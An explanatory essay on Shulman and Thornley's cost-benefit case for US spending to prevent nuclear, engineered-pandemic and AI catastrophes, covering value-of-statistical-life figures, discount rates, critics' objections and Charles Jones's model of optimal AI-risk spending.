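# Shulman and Thornley on cost-benefit analysis and spending to prevent AI catastrophe

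## The claim and how governments price a risk of death

Cost-benefit analysis (CBA) is a way of judging a policy by whether its benefits, measured in money, exceed its costs. Since the Reagan administration, presidents have required US agencies to apply this test to major regulations, and many of the benefits agencies count are prevented deaths. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the same test to preventing nuclear wars, AI disasters and pandemics from laboratory-engineered pathogens. They conclude that the US government should spend far more than it does on preventing such events, and that the interests of people alive now are enough to justify the spending.

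The argument is unusual because it counts only people alive now. Much of the best-known writing on these risks comes from longtermists, people with a particular concern for how humanity's long-term future goes. One prominent longtermist argument is that extinction would prevent an enormous number of good lives, so even a tiny cut in its probability is worth a great deal. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government shouldn't rely on this argument, since it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. So they make a case that doesn't depend on giving future generations any weight. A catastrophe that killed billions would kill a large share of today's citizens, and governments already have official prices for reducing a citizen's risk of dying. Using those prices and risk estimates taken mostly from other people, they calculate that a ten-year package costing less than $400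 billion passes a cost-benefit test even on cautious assumptions.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley first posted the text in 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. The Global Priorities Institute, the Oxford research centre where Thornley then worked, released a working paper version, Shulman and Thornley (2024). Shulman was an adviser to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Oxford University Press published the final version on 2 September 2025 in *Essays on Longtermism*, an open-access volume edited by Jacob Barrett, Hilary Greaves and David Thorstad. The calculation covers the decade from 2025 but uses official prices from 2021.

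### What a statistical life is

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year from some hazard, and each would pay $1,000 to eliminate that risk. On average the hazard would kill one of them, so together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life (VSL). It equals the amount each person would pay divided by the reduction in that person's risk: $1,000 / 0.0001 = $10 million.

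The name "value of a statistical life" (VSL) misleads people, because nobody in the example has offered $10 million to escape certain death, and most of them could not. The VSL is a rate of exchange between money and small risks, and it stops making sense when the risks are large. It can still be applied to catastrophes whose probability is low, because a programme that reduces that probability changes each citizen's risk by only a small amount. But the method ignores that the deaths would all happen together. A CBA counts a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving 300 million people exactly as much as saving 300,000 people for certain. Shulman and Thornley add no premium for deaths that happen together, so anyone who thinks that the loss of a whole society is worse than the same number of scattered deaths will find the resulting figure too low.

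Analysts use two methods to estimate how much people would pay to reduce their risk of death. One is to survey a representative sample about their stated preferences, asking how much each person would pay to lower their risk of dying this year, often by 0.01 percentage points (1 in 10,000). The other is to study revealed preferences, such as how much people spend on smoke alarms, bike helmets and airbags, and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. If two jobs are alike except that one carries an additional 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death and pays $1,180 more per year, the extra pay implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $11.8 million. Real jobs differ in other ways too, so economists use statistical methods to separate the premium for risk from the effects of skill, place and hours ("hedonic" wage studies). US agencies rely mainly on wage studies, while European agencies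 tend to rely on surveys.

Both methods have problems. Survey respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state, and a wage premium is informative only if workers know the risks and have other jobs open to them. Wage studies also concern accidents at work, which are very different from nuclear winter. Shulman and Thornley suspect that correcting for this difference would strengthen their case. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 2010 and the UK Treasury in 2003 both recommended a higher VSL for cancer than for accidents because cancer is usually a more unpleasant way to die, and Shulman and Thornley suggest doing the same for deaths from an engineered plague or from famine after a nuclear war. That seems to me a reasonable guess about preferences, but a wage study cannot test it.

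The Department of Transportation's main VSL for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million to allow for uncertainty. The EPA's central figure for that year was about $12.2 million, and the Department of Health and Human Services used about $12.1 million. Shulman and Thornley use $7 million for their cautious case and $11.8 million for the one they find more reasonable.

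The prices used in medicine are much lower. US analysts often cite a threshold of $50,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), meaning a year of life in full health, and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends £20,000 to £30,000. An $11.8 million VSL spread evenly over forty remaining years comes to $295,000 a year. A sceptic could fairly ask why governments should use the road-safety price for preventing catastrophes rather than the medical one. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure has no particular normative significance, and that inflation and income growth since the mid-1990s alone would lift it above $100,000, though that is still below $295,000. They also rerun their calculation at $100,000 per QALY and find that the package still passes, but only just.

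### Discounting and the benefit-cost ratio

Costs usually come before benefits, so analysts convert both to their value today. At a yearly discount rate *r*, a benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years has a present value of *B* / (1 + *r*)^*t*. In *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews regulations for the White House, gives the example of a $200 million cost discounted at 7%, which counts as $187 million if it begins one year after the base year and $163 million if it begins three years after. The usual reasons for discounting are that money could earn a return in the meantime and that people prefer good things sooner.

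Dividing discounted benefits by discounted costs gives the benefit-cost ratio, and a policy passes if the ratio is above 1. Take the 10,000 people again, and suppose that removing their hazard costs $6 million today but prevents the one expected death ten years from now. The choice of rate then settles the matter:

| Discount rate | Present value of the $10 million benefit | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
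| 2% | $8.2 million | 1.37 |
| 3% | $7.4 million | 1.24 |
| 7% | $5.1 million | 0.85 |

Shulman and Thornley take their discount rates of 3% and 7% from OIRA's instructions to agencies. In their cautious case, they use 7% and assume that the government pays the full cost at the start of the decade while the whole reduction in risk comes at the end, which halves the benefits.

Discounting has a manageable effect over ten years but would shrink benefits drastically over two centuries. At 7%, a benefit worth $1 trillion in 200 years counts for about $1.3 million today. An argument that relied on benefits to distant generations would therefore have to begin by disputing the discount rate, which an argument based on people alive today can mostly avoid.

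### US guidance in late 2026

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), on a page effective from March 2026, sets the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, 20% above the 2021 figure. The department adjusts the VSL for both inflation and growth in real incomes. Inflation also raises the cost of vaccines and laboratories, so only the growth in real incomes improves the benefit-cost ratio.

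The White House budget office sets discount rates for regulatory analysis in Circular A-4. Under the 2003 version, agencies were to use both 3% and 7%. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced these with 2%, as EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* recounts. The default rate was lower for very distant effects, and fell to 1.1% for the years 2164 to 2172, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. One of the draft's nine peer reviewers wrote in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* that most of the reviewers thought the change to the discount rate ill-advised. On 31 January 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, which directed the budget office to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 one.

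The 7% rate had lost its official standing by the time the working paper came out, but regained it before the book was published. This makes little difference to the argument, because Shulman and Thornley had always treated 7% as the hard case for their argument. A 2% rate would have made their discounted benefits about 60% larger.

A change at the EPA is more awkward for Shulman and Thornley. In January 2026 the agency stopped putting a money value on the deaths and illnesses that its new clean air rules would prevent, Bloomberg Law reported in *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). The change covers ozone and fine particles. The EPA had published such values since the 1990s, according to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution’s Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments*, but now considers the estimates too uncertain. Its administrator,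 Lee Zeldin, replied to critics that the agency would still consider lives saved when setting limits, ABC News (2026) reported. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's method of pricing health risks, told Newsday that a zero value for expected lives saved was "unprecedented". He said the air rules in question account for a dominant share of the mortality benefits of recent EPA regulations.

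The EPA still uses cost-benefit analysis. When it repealed most of its carbon standards for power plants in September 2026, it prepared an analysis that put the savings at $160 billion, as GAO, the congressional auditor, noted in *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*. But its reason for dropping the money values, if other agencies adopted it, would weaken the case for preventing catastrophes much more than the case for clean air. Estimates of deaths from fine particles draw on decades of health data. No event has ever killed 5 billion people, Shulman and Thornley's threshold for a global catastrophe, and every estimate of the probability of one is partly a judgement call. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (2026) argues that uncertainty has always been part of regulatory analysis and does not justify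 leaving the benefits out. That seems right as economics, since leaving a benefit out has the same effect as valuing it at zero. In practice, though, Shulman and Thornley present their proposal as extending a standard tool to a neglected field, and one of the tool's main users has begun to drop part of it.

The executive orders and Circular A-4 apply only when an agency writes a rule. Shulman and Thornley mostly want money for research, vaccines and early detection of pathogens, and Congress can decide not to fund these without having to do any analysis.

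### Earlier versions of the argument

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004. Shulman and Thornley name him as a precedent for using cost-benefit analysis to argue for more spending to prevent catastrophes. They also credit him with a worry similar to their own about the longtermist argument, that giving future people enough weight would justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today.

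Shulman and Thornley use Jason Matheny's 2007 article "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction" as an example of what to avoid. They say Matheny calculated cost-effectiveness on longtermist assumptions, then compared the result with thresholds from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They object that a government that funded everything passing this test would soon spend more than most of its citizens could accept. Seth Baum came closer to their position in 2015, when he argued that the case for further efforts against catastrophe need not appeal to far-future benefits, although the far future might still inspire people to act.

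Shulman had already given a rough version of the calculation in 2021, in an interview with Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. At $4 million per life, the lives of all Americans are worth about $1,300 trillion. If the risk of extinction this century is one in six, which is the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for existential risk as a whole, then a relative reduction of 1 percent in that risk is worth about $2.2 trillion to the United States alone.

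The interview's figure shows how large the stakes are, but not what the government would buy, what it would cost or how much safer people would be. Shulman and Thornley list programmes with a price and an assumed effect on the risk, discount the benefits by the official rules, and check whether the package still passes a cost-benefit test when only Americans alive today count. They also make a political proposal that goes beyond Baum's point about motivation, which is that longtermists should ask governments only for what passes this test and whatever else citizens are willing to pay for on moral grounds.

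## From catastrophe risk to a dollar value

Shulman and Thornley estimate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster within the next ten years, which is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They derive the figure from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, most of which come from his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% from AI and 3% from an engineered pandemic, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. An existential catastrophe is one that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise.

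If the three risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. If the risk *x* is the same in each of the ten decades, then (1 − *x*)^10 = 0.83, so *x* is about 1.85%. A global catastrophe kills at least 5 billion people out of fewer than 9 billion, so if everyone is equally exposed, each person's chance of dying in one is at least 5/9, and 1.85% × 5/9 = 1.03%. About 6% of Americans will die of something else during the decade, which lowers the average American's chance of dying in a catastrophe to roughly 1%.

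Some of these inputs look high. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at only 0.1%, and the 5% figure belongs in the sum only if a full-scale war would kill 5 billion people. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez estimated that famine after a US-Russian exchange would kill 5.5 billion in expectation, but Shulman expects fewer warheads, a milder nuclear winter and more successful emergency measures. He and Thornley still expect billions of deaths, and they put the probability of such a war nearer 3%. Ord's 10% for AI also includes outcomes in which humanity permanently loses control of its future but most people survive, which would not meet the chapter's definition of a global catastrophe.

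Other inputs look low. Ord's 3% leaves out engineered pandemics that kill billions but that humanity recovers from. Shulman and Thornley cite forecasts from the forecasting website Metaculus that imply a 7.6% chance by 2100 of an engineered pathogen killing a tenth of humanity within a span of five years or less. They concede that the most dangerous period for AI and pathogens may be more than a decade away, but they think better preparation in later decades would partly offset this.

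None of these errors directly affects the dollar figure. The cost-benefit calculation uses only how many percentage points a programme would cut from the risk, and the 1% figure serves to show that there is enough risk to cut.

### What the package costs

Most of the measures Shulman and Thornley recommend concern pandemics. They want better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the viral families most likely to cause a pandemic, safer laboratories and better methods for tracing an engineered pathogen to its makers. They also want a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a proposed network to monitor waterways and wastewater for unusual changes in the frequency of biological agents. Their nuclear recommendations include taking US missiles off hair-trigger alert, keeping AI out of nuclear command systems and reviving arms-control treaties. They also propose government funding for research on AI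 safety and governance.

They add up the cost for ten years in a footnote:

| Item | Basis | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness | President Joe Biden's 2023 budget request of $88.2 billion for five years, doubled | $176.4 billion |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory | $18.4 billion to build, $10.4 billion a year to run | $122.4 billion |
| Biological Weapons Convention | $80 million a year | $0.8 billion |
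| Nuclear measures | Upper guess | $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | Upper guess | $10 billion |
| Total | | $319.6 billion |

Shulman and Thornley round their itemised total up to "less than $400 billion", which leaves a cushion of about $80 billion. About 94% of the itemised total is for biological threats. The nuclear and AI figures are round guesses, and the nuclear one may omit drawbacks that matter more than the spending. Taking missiles off alert requires little money, but opponents would say it weakens deterrence, and a treaty may require concessions to Russia or Iran. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about what these nuclear measures would do.

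### How much the package would reduce the risk

Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole package would lower the probability of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points (pp). They say a full defence would need more space than a chapter allows, so they illustrate the assumption with an enormous set of possible worlds. These worlds match ours in everything we know and differ in what we are unsure of, and each possibility is as common among them as the evidence makes it likely. Shulman and Thornley claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds, and call this a low bar.

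The illustration makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence, since "1 in 1,000 worlds" is another way of writing 0.1pp. The Forum curator who selected the 2023 post thought this was the weakest number in the calculation and the one most in need of further work. For example, the chapter has no estimate of how much an observatory would shorten the time to detection, or how much a shorter delay would lower the odds of billions of deaths.

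If the total risk this decade is 1.85%, the assumed cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove about one-twentieth of it. That seems modest for a programme that would multiply current spending on these dangers. But Shulman and Thornley regard 0.5 percentage points as a better estimate, and a cut of that size would remove more than a quarter of the risk within ten years. This is a much bolder claim, especially as some of the pathogens, warheads and AI systems concerned are in other countries.

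### The value of the reduction

The remaining steps are simple arithmetic. A cut of 0.1pp in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by at least 5/9 of that, or 0.055pp. Across 330 million people, this prevents 181,500 expected deaths. At the cautious VSL of $7 million, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Ten years' discounting at 7% then halves it:

$1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 = $646 billion

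The costs come to $400 billion, so the benefit-cost ratio is about 1.6. The package would cost about $1,200 per American, for a reduction in risk worth just under $2,000 to each of them today.

The $646 billion includes the benefit to children born during the decade. To exclude them, Shulman and Thornley estimate that about 80% of the years of life saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans alive in 2025, so they reduce the benefit to $517 billion. This adjustment is cautious because a VSL is applied to deaths, not years of life, and children born after 2025 would account for a smaller share of the deaths than of the years lost.

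Shulman and Thornley also run the calculation with a medical price, $100,000 per year of healthy life. Preventing a catastrophe would save Americans about 14.6 billion expected years of life if everyone would otherwise have died. Multiplying by 0.001, 5/9 and $100,000, and discounting as before, gives $412 billion, only 3% above the $400 billion cost. This figure includes people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley do not combine the medical price with the adjustment for counting only people alive now, but taking 80% of the figure to do so leaves about $330 billion. That is less than $400 billion but slightly more than the itemised $319.6 billion, so with both adjustments the package roughly breaks even on the cautious inputs.

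Shulman and Thornley find it more reasonable to assume a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, the central VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate. These inputs give benefits of $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. The larger cut in risk multiplies the benefit by five, and the higher VSL and lower discount rate together multiply it by about two and a half.

The break-even point can be calculated from the chapter's figures, though the chapter doesn't state it. On the cautious inputs, each 0.1pp cut in risk is worth $646 billion, so a $400 billion package pays for itself if it cuts the risk by 400/646 of 0.1pp, or about 0.06pp. The benefits in the table below come from Shulman and Thornley, except in the fourth row, which keeps the 0.1pp cut but uses their preferred prices. The break-even cuts are all calculated by division.

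| Inputs | Benefit | Benefit-cost ratio | Cut needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1pp cut, $7 million VSL, 7% | $646 billion | 1.6 | 0.062pp |
| The same, only Americans alive in 2025 | $517 billion | 1.3 | 0.077pp |
| 0.1pp cut, $100,000 per healthy year, 7% | $412 billion | 1.03 | 0.097pp |
| 0.1pp cut, $11.8 million VSL, 3% | $1.6 trillion | 4 | 0.025pp |
| 0.5pp cut, $11.8 million VSL, 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20 | 0.025pp |

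As one Forum commenter pointed out, the 2023 draft of Circular A-4 recommended this kind of break-even analysis for catastrophes. An agency may know roughly how bad an event would be but not how much a rule would change its probability, so it can judge whether the change needed to justify the rule is believable. On the cautious inputs, the package has to reduce the probability of a catastrophe by about 6 in 10,000, which is a thirtieth of the risk implied by Ord's estimates. If the true risk were a tenth of what those estimates imply, the package would have to remove a third of it.

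Other forecasts lead to lower values. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* applies a similar method to forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with a $7 million VSL and a 3% discount rate. Removing 1% of the catastrophic risk up to 2050 is worth about $44 billion, nearly half of it from nuclear war. At that value, a $400 billion programme would have to remove about 9% of the risk to break even, and ten years of spending would have to keep the risk down until 2050.

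The same measures would also prevent smaller disasters and protect people in other countries, but none of these figures include those benefits. Shulman and Thornley note that the Biden administration counted harm to foreigners when it priced carbon emissions, so there was an American precedent for including benefits to them.

### Ord's objections to the numbers

Ord, whose estimates supply the risk figures, was sympathetic to the argument from present people's interests when the text appeared on the Forum in 2023, but he doubted that the numbers were good enough to secure the funding. His main objection was that cost-benefit analysis applies to each additional dollar, while a ratio of 1.6 is an average over the whole package. If half the money bought three-quarters of the safety, that half would yield about $485 billion in benefits for $200 billion. The other half would yield only $161 billion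 for the same outlay, so a government following the test should refuse to fund it. Ord expected that the package would have to shrink considerably to pass.

The Forum's curator worried that grouping the measures might lead Congress to fund weak items because they belong to a popular package, or to pass most of the package but drop the part that does the most good.

Thornley agreed that a fuller analysis would have to assess the parts separately. He replied that the inputs behind the 1.6 were deliberately harsh, including the VSL, the discount rate and the cut of only 0.1pp, and that the figure left out the benefit of preventing smaller catastrophes. He thought each measure might well pass on its own with more reasonable inputs. He and Shulman then added a paragraph, still in the published chapter, giving the 0.5pp estimate and the ratio of more than 20.

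The conservative value of a statistical life (VSL) and discount rate are a good reply, since using the central VSL and a 3% rate raises the benefit-cost ratio to 4 without changing the assumed effect. Raising the assumed effect to 0.5 percentage points is a weaker reply, because it replaces one unsupported judgement with a more favourable one and does not show how much of the effect comes from each measure.

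Shulman and Thornley make a separate argument for pandemic spending that does not rely on global catastrophes. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, which suggests a yearly risk of 1%. Lowering that risk to 0.8% would be worth 0.002 × $16 trillion, or $32 billion a year, and the pandemic measures cost about $30 billion a year. This argument covers most of the package and uses an observed frequency instead of a forecast. But the measures again pass only narrowly on average, so Ord's question about the least effective dollars still applies. Cutler and Summers assumed 625,000 deaths, about half the eventual confirmed toll, so $16 trillion may be too low.

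If pandemic spending can be justified in this way, the other measures are much easier to justify. The nuclear and AI measures cost $20 billion together, and on the cautious inputs they break even if they cut the risk of global catastrophe by 0.003 percentage points, or 3 in 100,000.

Another commenter, who had worked on risk policy in the British government, thought a benefit-cost ratio of 1.6 was too low even if every dollar were equally effective, because projects go wrong, administration costs money, and many health programmes have much higher ratios. He suggested 3 as a reasonable bar and 5 as a good case for action. His reading of the disaster preparedness literature suggested returns of up to about 10 to 1, so he thought the cautious figure understated the case.

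### Smaller countries

Ord also pointed out that the result does not hold for most other countries. Britain has about a fifth of the American population, and he put its official value of a life at about £2 million, roughly a fifth of the American figure. The benefits to Britain would therefore be about 25 times smaller, and he concluded that the package would fail a cost-benefit test there by a factor of about 25.

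The gap is somewhat smaller than that. The American package has a benefit-cost ratio of 1.6, so dividing its benefits by 25 makes the costs about 15 times the benefits. The British figure of £2 million, then about $2.5 million, is a fifth of the central American VSL but more than a third of the $7 million used in the cautious case. Correcting for this makes the costs about nine times the benefits. The objection still holds because even the ratio of 20 falls below 1 when divided by 25, so Britain could not justify buying the whole package for its own citizens on any set of inputs that Shulman and Thornley use.

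Thornley answered that countries could share the cost. The chapter's example is a $1 trillion measure that would cut the risk by 0.1pp. On the cautious inputs, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition whose members all become safer. Ord replied that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach even when they benefit everyone, and that relying on them weakens the claim that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough. Thornley pointed to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, cost-benefit analysis favoured American action even if no other country joined, and favoured it more strongly if others did. That precedent supports the American case more than the British one, because Britain would gain too little to start alone.

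### Guesswork

Ord's remaining objection was that an educated guess about effectiveness decides the result. Analysts usually distrust a large spending proposal that depends on such a guess, and officials with limited time may give it low priority even if it passes a cost-benefit test. Thornley agreed that speculative estimates are a major problem and that improving them should be a high priority, but said an unbiased guess is as likely to be too low as too high.

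This is correct as a point about expected value. The benefit is proportional to the reduction in risk, so uncertainty about the reduction does not lower the expected benefit as long as the estimate is right on average. But it is hard to know whether the estimate is unbiased. People who design and recommend a programme tend to overrate it, and there is so far no record of prevented global catastrophes to check their estimates against.

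Eric Johnson, a law professor, used an earlier cost-benefit analysis to show how much a guess can matter. In *Catastrophe*, Richard Posner asked whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator on Long Island, was worth the small chance that it would destroy the Earth. He put the chance at 1 in 10 million a year and found a net loss of $100 million over ten years. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Johnson raised the guessed research benefits from $250 million to $350 million a year, lowered Posner's value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion.

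The cautious version of Shulman and Thornley's calculation is also sensitive to the assumed cut in risk. Halving that cut to 0.05pp lowers the benefit to $323 billion, less than the package's $400 billion cost. With the central VSL and a 3% discount rate, the package would fail the cost-benefit test only if the cut fell to a quarter of the assumed 0.1pp.

### Whether a price for small risks applies to catastrophes

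Posner valued a life at only $50,000. Wage studies suggested about $5 million, but he reduced this a hundredfold because he thought willingness to pay falls faster than the risk does. Someone who would want $500 to accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death might accept a 1-in-10-million risk for nothing. If the same reduction applied to Shulman and Thornley's package, its 181,500 expected lives would be worth only about $13 billion before discounting, and nearly all the spending would fail the cost-benefit test.

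Johnson rejects the reduction, arguing that a death is equally bad however unlikely it was beforehand. In his view, people's willingness to pay disproportionately little to avoid tiny risks shows only that they handle such risks irrationally, and cost-benefit analysis should correct for this. Using the full $5 million per life and a population of 6 billion, he puts the loss from human extinction at $30 quadrillion, even without counting future generations. His argument creates a problem for anyone who defends the VSL as a measure of what citizens want, because the VSL comes from people's choices about risk. An analyst who overrules those choices when they look irrational needs another justification for the dollar value.

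Shulman and Thornley can largely avoid this dispute because the risk reduction they are pricing is not tiny. A reduction of 0.055pp over the decade is 5.5 in 10,000, or 0.55 in 10,000 per year, which is about half the yearly reduction of 1 in 10,000 that surveys often use. The package is therefore close to the range in which economists measure the VSL, and its yearly reduction is hundreds of times larger than the yearly risk that Posner was pricing.

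The match becomes worse when the package is split into its parts, as Ord's main objection requires. On the cautious inputs, the extra $0.8 billion over ten years for the Biological Weapons Convention would break even if it lowered each American's risk of death by about 7 in 10 million. No wage study measures a difference that small. To price it, an analyst has to assume that the amount people would pay stays proportional to the reduction in risk, however small the reduction, an assumption that Posner rejected.

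## What the argument implies for AI alone, at low and high risk

AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the package, or about $1 billion a year for research on safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley do not test that item separately, but their figures let us do so. On the cautious inputs, cutting the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1pp is worth $646 billion, so $10 billion breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.0015pp, which is about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

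How demanding that is depends partly on how much AI risk there is to remove. Ord's 10% for the century works out at about 1% a decade if the risk is constant. He reached the 10% by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance that such AI leads to existential catastrophe. Forecasters now expect the technology much sooner. The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner report in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026) that the median Metaculus forecast in April 2026 for AI that can outperform people at all economically valuable work was 2032. Someone who keeps Ord's 20%, is confident of that date and expects any disaster to follow quickly should put this decade's risk close to 20%.

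Other estimates are far lower. In March 2026, Metaculus users put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%. AI accounted for about 3 percentage points of that, or roughly 0.4% a decade. Growiec and Prettner cite "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, who put the AI risk at 0.38%, or about 0.05% a decade if it is spread evenly to 2100. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has said less than 0.01%. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given higher figures in interviews, from 10% to 25%, usually without a method that anyone could check.

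The table shows what share of the risk a programme must remove to break even on the cautious inputs. The figures come from dividing each programme's cost by the chapter's value of $646 billion for each 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk.

| AI risk this decade | $10 billion programme | $1 trillion programme |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% of the risk | Cannot break even |
| 1% | 0.15% | 15% |
| 20% | 0.008% | 0.8% |

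People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 20% can therefore agree on spending the $10 billion, provided they think the research would do some good. They will disagree about spending the trillion, because to break even it would have to remove 15% of a 1% risk, which is a demanding target, but only 0.8% of a 20% risk. They will also disagree about measures that slow the economy. US GDP is about $31 trillion, so a policy that kept it 1% lower for ten years would cost about $3.1 trillion. To break even, it would have to remove nearly half of a 1% risk but only about 2.4% of a 20% risk.

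The figures in the 20% row are valid only for small reductions in risk. Eliminating a 20% risk entirely would be worth about $780,000 to each American before discounting, which is more than most people could pay.

Even the $10 billion would be a large increase. The only federal programme Shulman and Thornley mention is the National Science Foundation's $20 million in AI safety grants in 2023. In September 2025 the economist Judith Chevalier wrote in *Existential AI risk* that Congress and the president were cutting spending on AI risk in their 2026 budgets but maintaining it for asteroid defence.

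### Jones's model of optimal spending

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, reaches much larger sums in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). Like Shulman and Thornley, he gives future generations no weight in his main case. He starts from COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He then applies a VSL of $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If spending removed the whole risk, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year for twenty years.

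It would not, so Jones builds a model in which effectiveness matters. A representative person has income *y* and divides it between consumption *c* and mitigation *x*. At the end of the period, perhaps ten years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. If people survive, the rest of their lives is worth *V*, discounted by β. The person chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) β*V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*.

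At the best choice, the last dollar does as much good by reducing the risk as it would have done as consumption. If *s* is the share of income spent on mitigation, that condition becomes

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests it is at least 0.01, and he takes the risk to be 1%. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 times yearly consumption per person, which was $56,000 in 2023. Multiplying the effectiveness, the risk and this ratio gives 1.8%, his rough lower bound for the share of GDP to spend.

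For the full calculation, he has to assume how much any given amount of spending reduces the risk. In his baseline, half of the risk can't be removed at any level of spending, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. That would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, with diminishing returns after that. The optimal share is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the optimal share is 8.3%, and at 0.1% it is zero, because even the first dollar does more good as consumption.

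Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from a range of 0% to 2% and varying the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the length of the period. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

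Jones's percentages look too high for the risks he attaches to them. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $136,000 per person at $86,000 a year. It lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The cost is about four times the benefit, so the spending would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Jones appears to have mismatched his units. After adjusting for age and discounting, he values a life at about 120 times one year's consumption, but his equation counts ten years of forgone consumption as if it were one year's.

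Counting all ten years has the same effect in his equation as dividing the risk by ten, so the correction is easy to make:

| Optimal spending, share of GDP a year | Risk in Jones's model | Risk needed if all ten years count |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.1% | 1% |
| 8.3% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 15.8% | 1% | 10% |
| 23.2% | 2% | 20% |

On the corrected figures, spending starts to be worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. Jones's most quotable conclusion, that even a 1% risk justifies very large sums, therefore no longer holds, though he repeated it to Gilson (2026) for a Stanford article. The case for spending at higher risks still holds. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If that risk fell within the next ten years, his model would still support spending 8% to 16% of GDP a year.

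### How much safety the money buys

Jones is much more pessimistic than Shulman and Thornley about how much risk spending can remove. On his baseline, $400 billion would remove less than 0.5% of the risk, whereas Shulman and Thornley assume that their package, at the same price, removes 5.4%. Their reduction is about twelve times his as a share of the risk, and more than twenty times his in percentage points.

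The level of risk also affects whether the $10 billion programme passes a cost-benefit test. With Jones's assumptions and a 1% risk, the programme would have about a 1 in 900,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, far below the 1 in 65,000 needed to pass. At a 20% risk, the chance would be about 1 in 45,000, and the programme would pass. So people who hold these different estimates of the risk would agree on a modest programme only if the first few billion dollars were at least fourteen times as effective as in Jones's baseline.

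There is some reason to think the first dollars spent would reduce risk more than Jones's curve implies. He set the curve by guessing what spending a whole year's GDP would achieve, and its low end is almost a straight line, so the first $10 billion buys scarcely more safety than the fortieth $10 billion. But a small research field usually has a few promising projects waiting for money, and funding these should achieve more per dollar than a $31 trillion effort would on average, though nobody has measured how much more.

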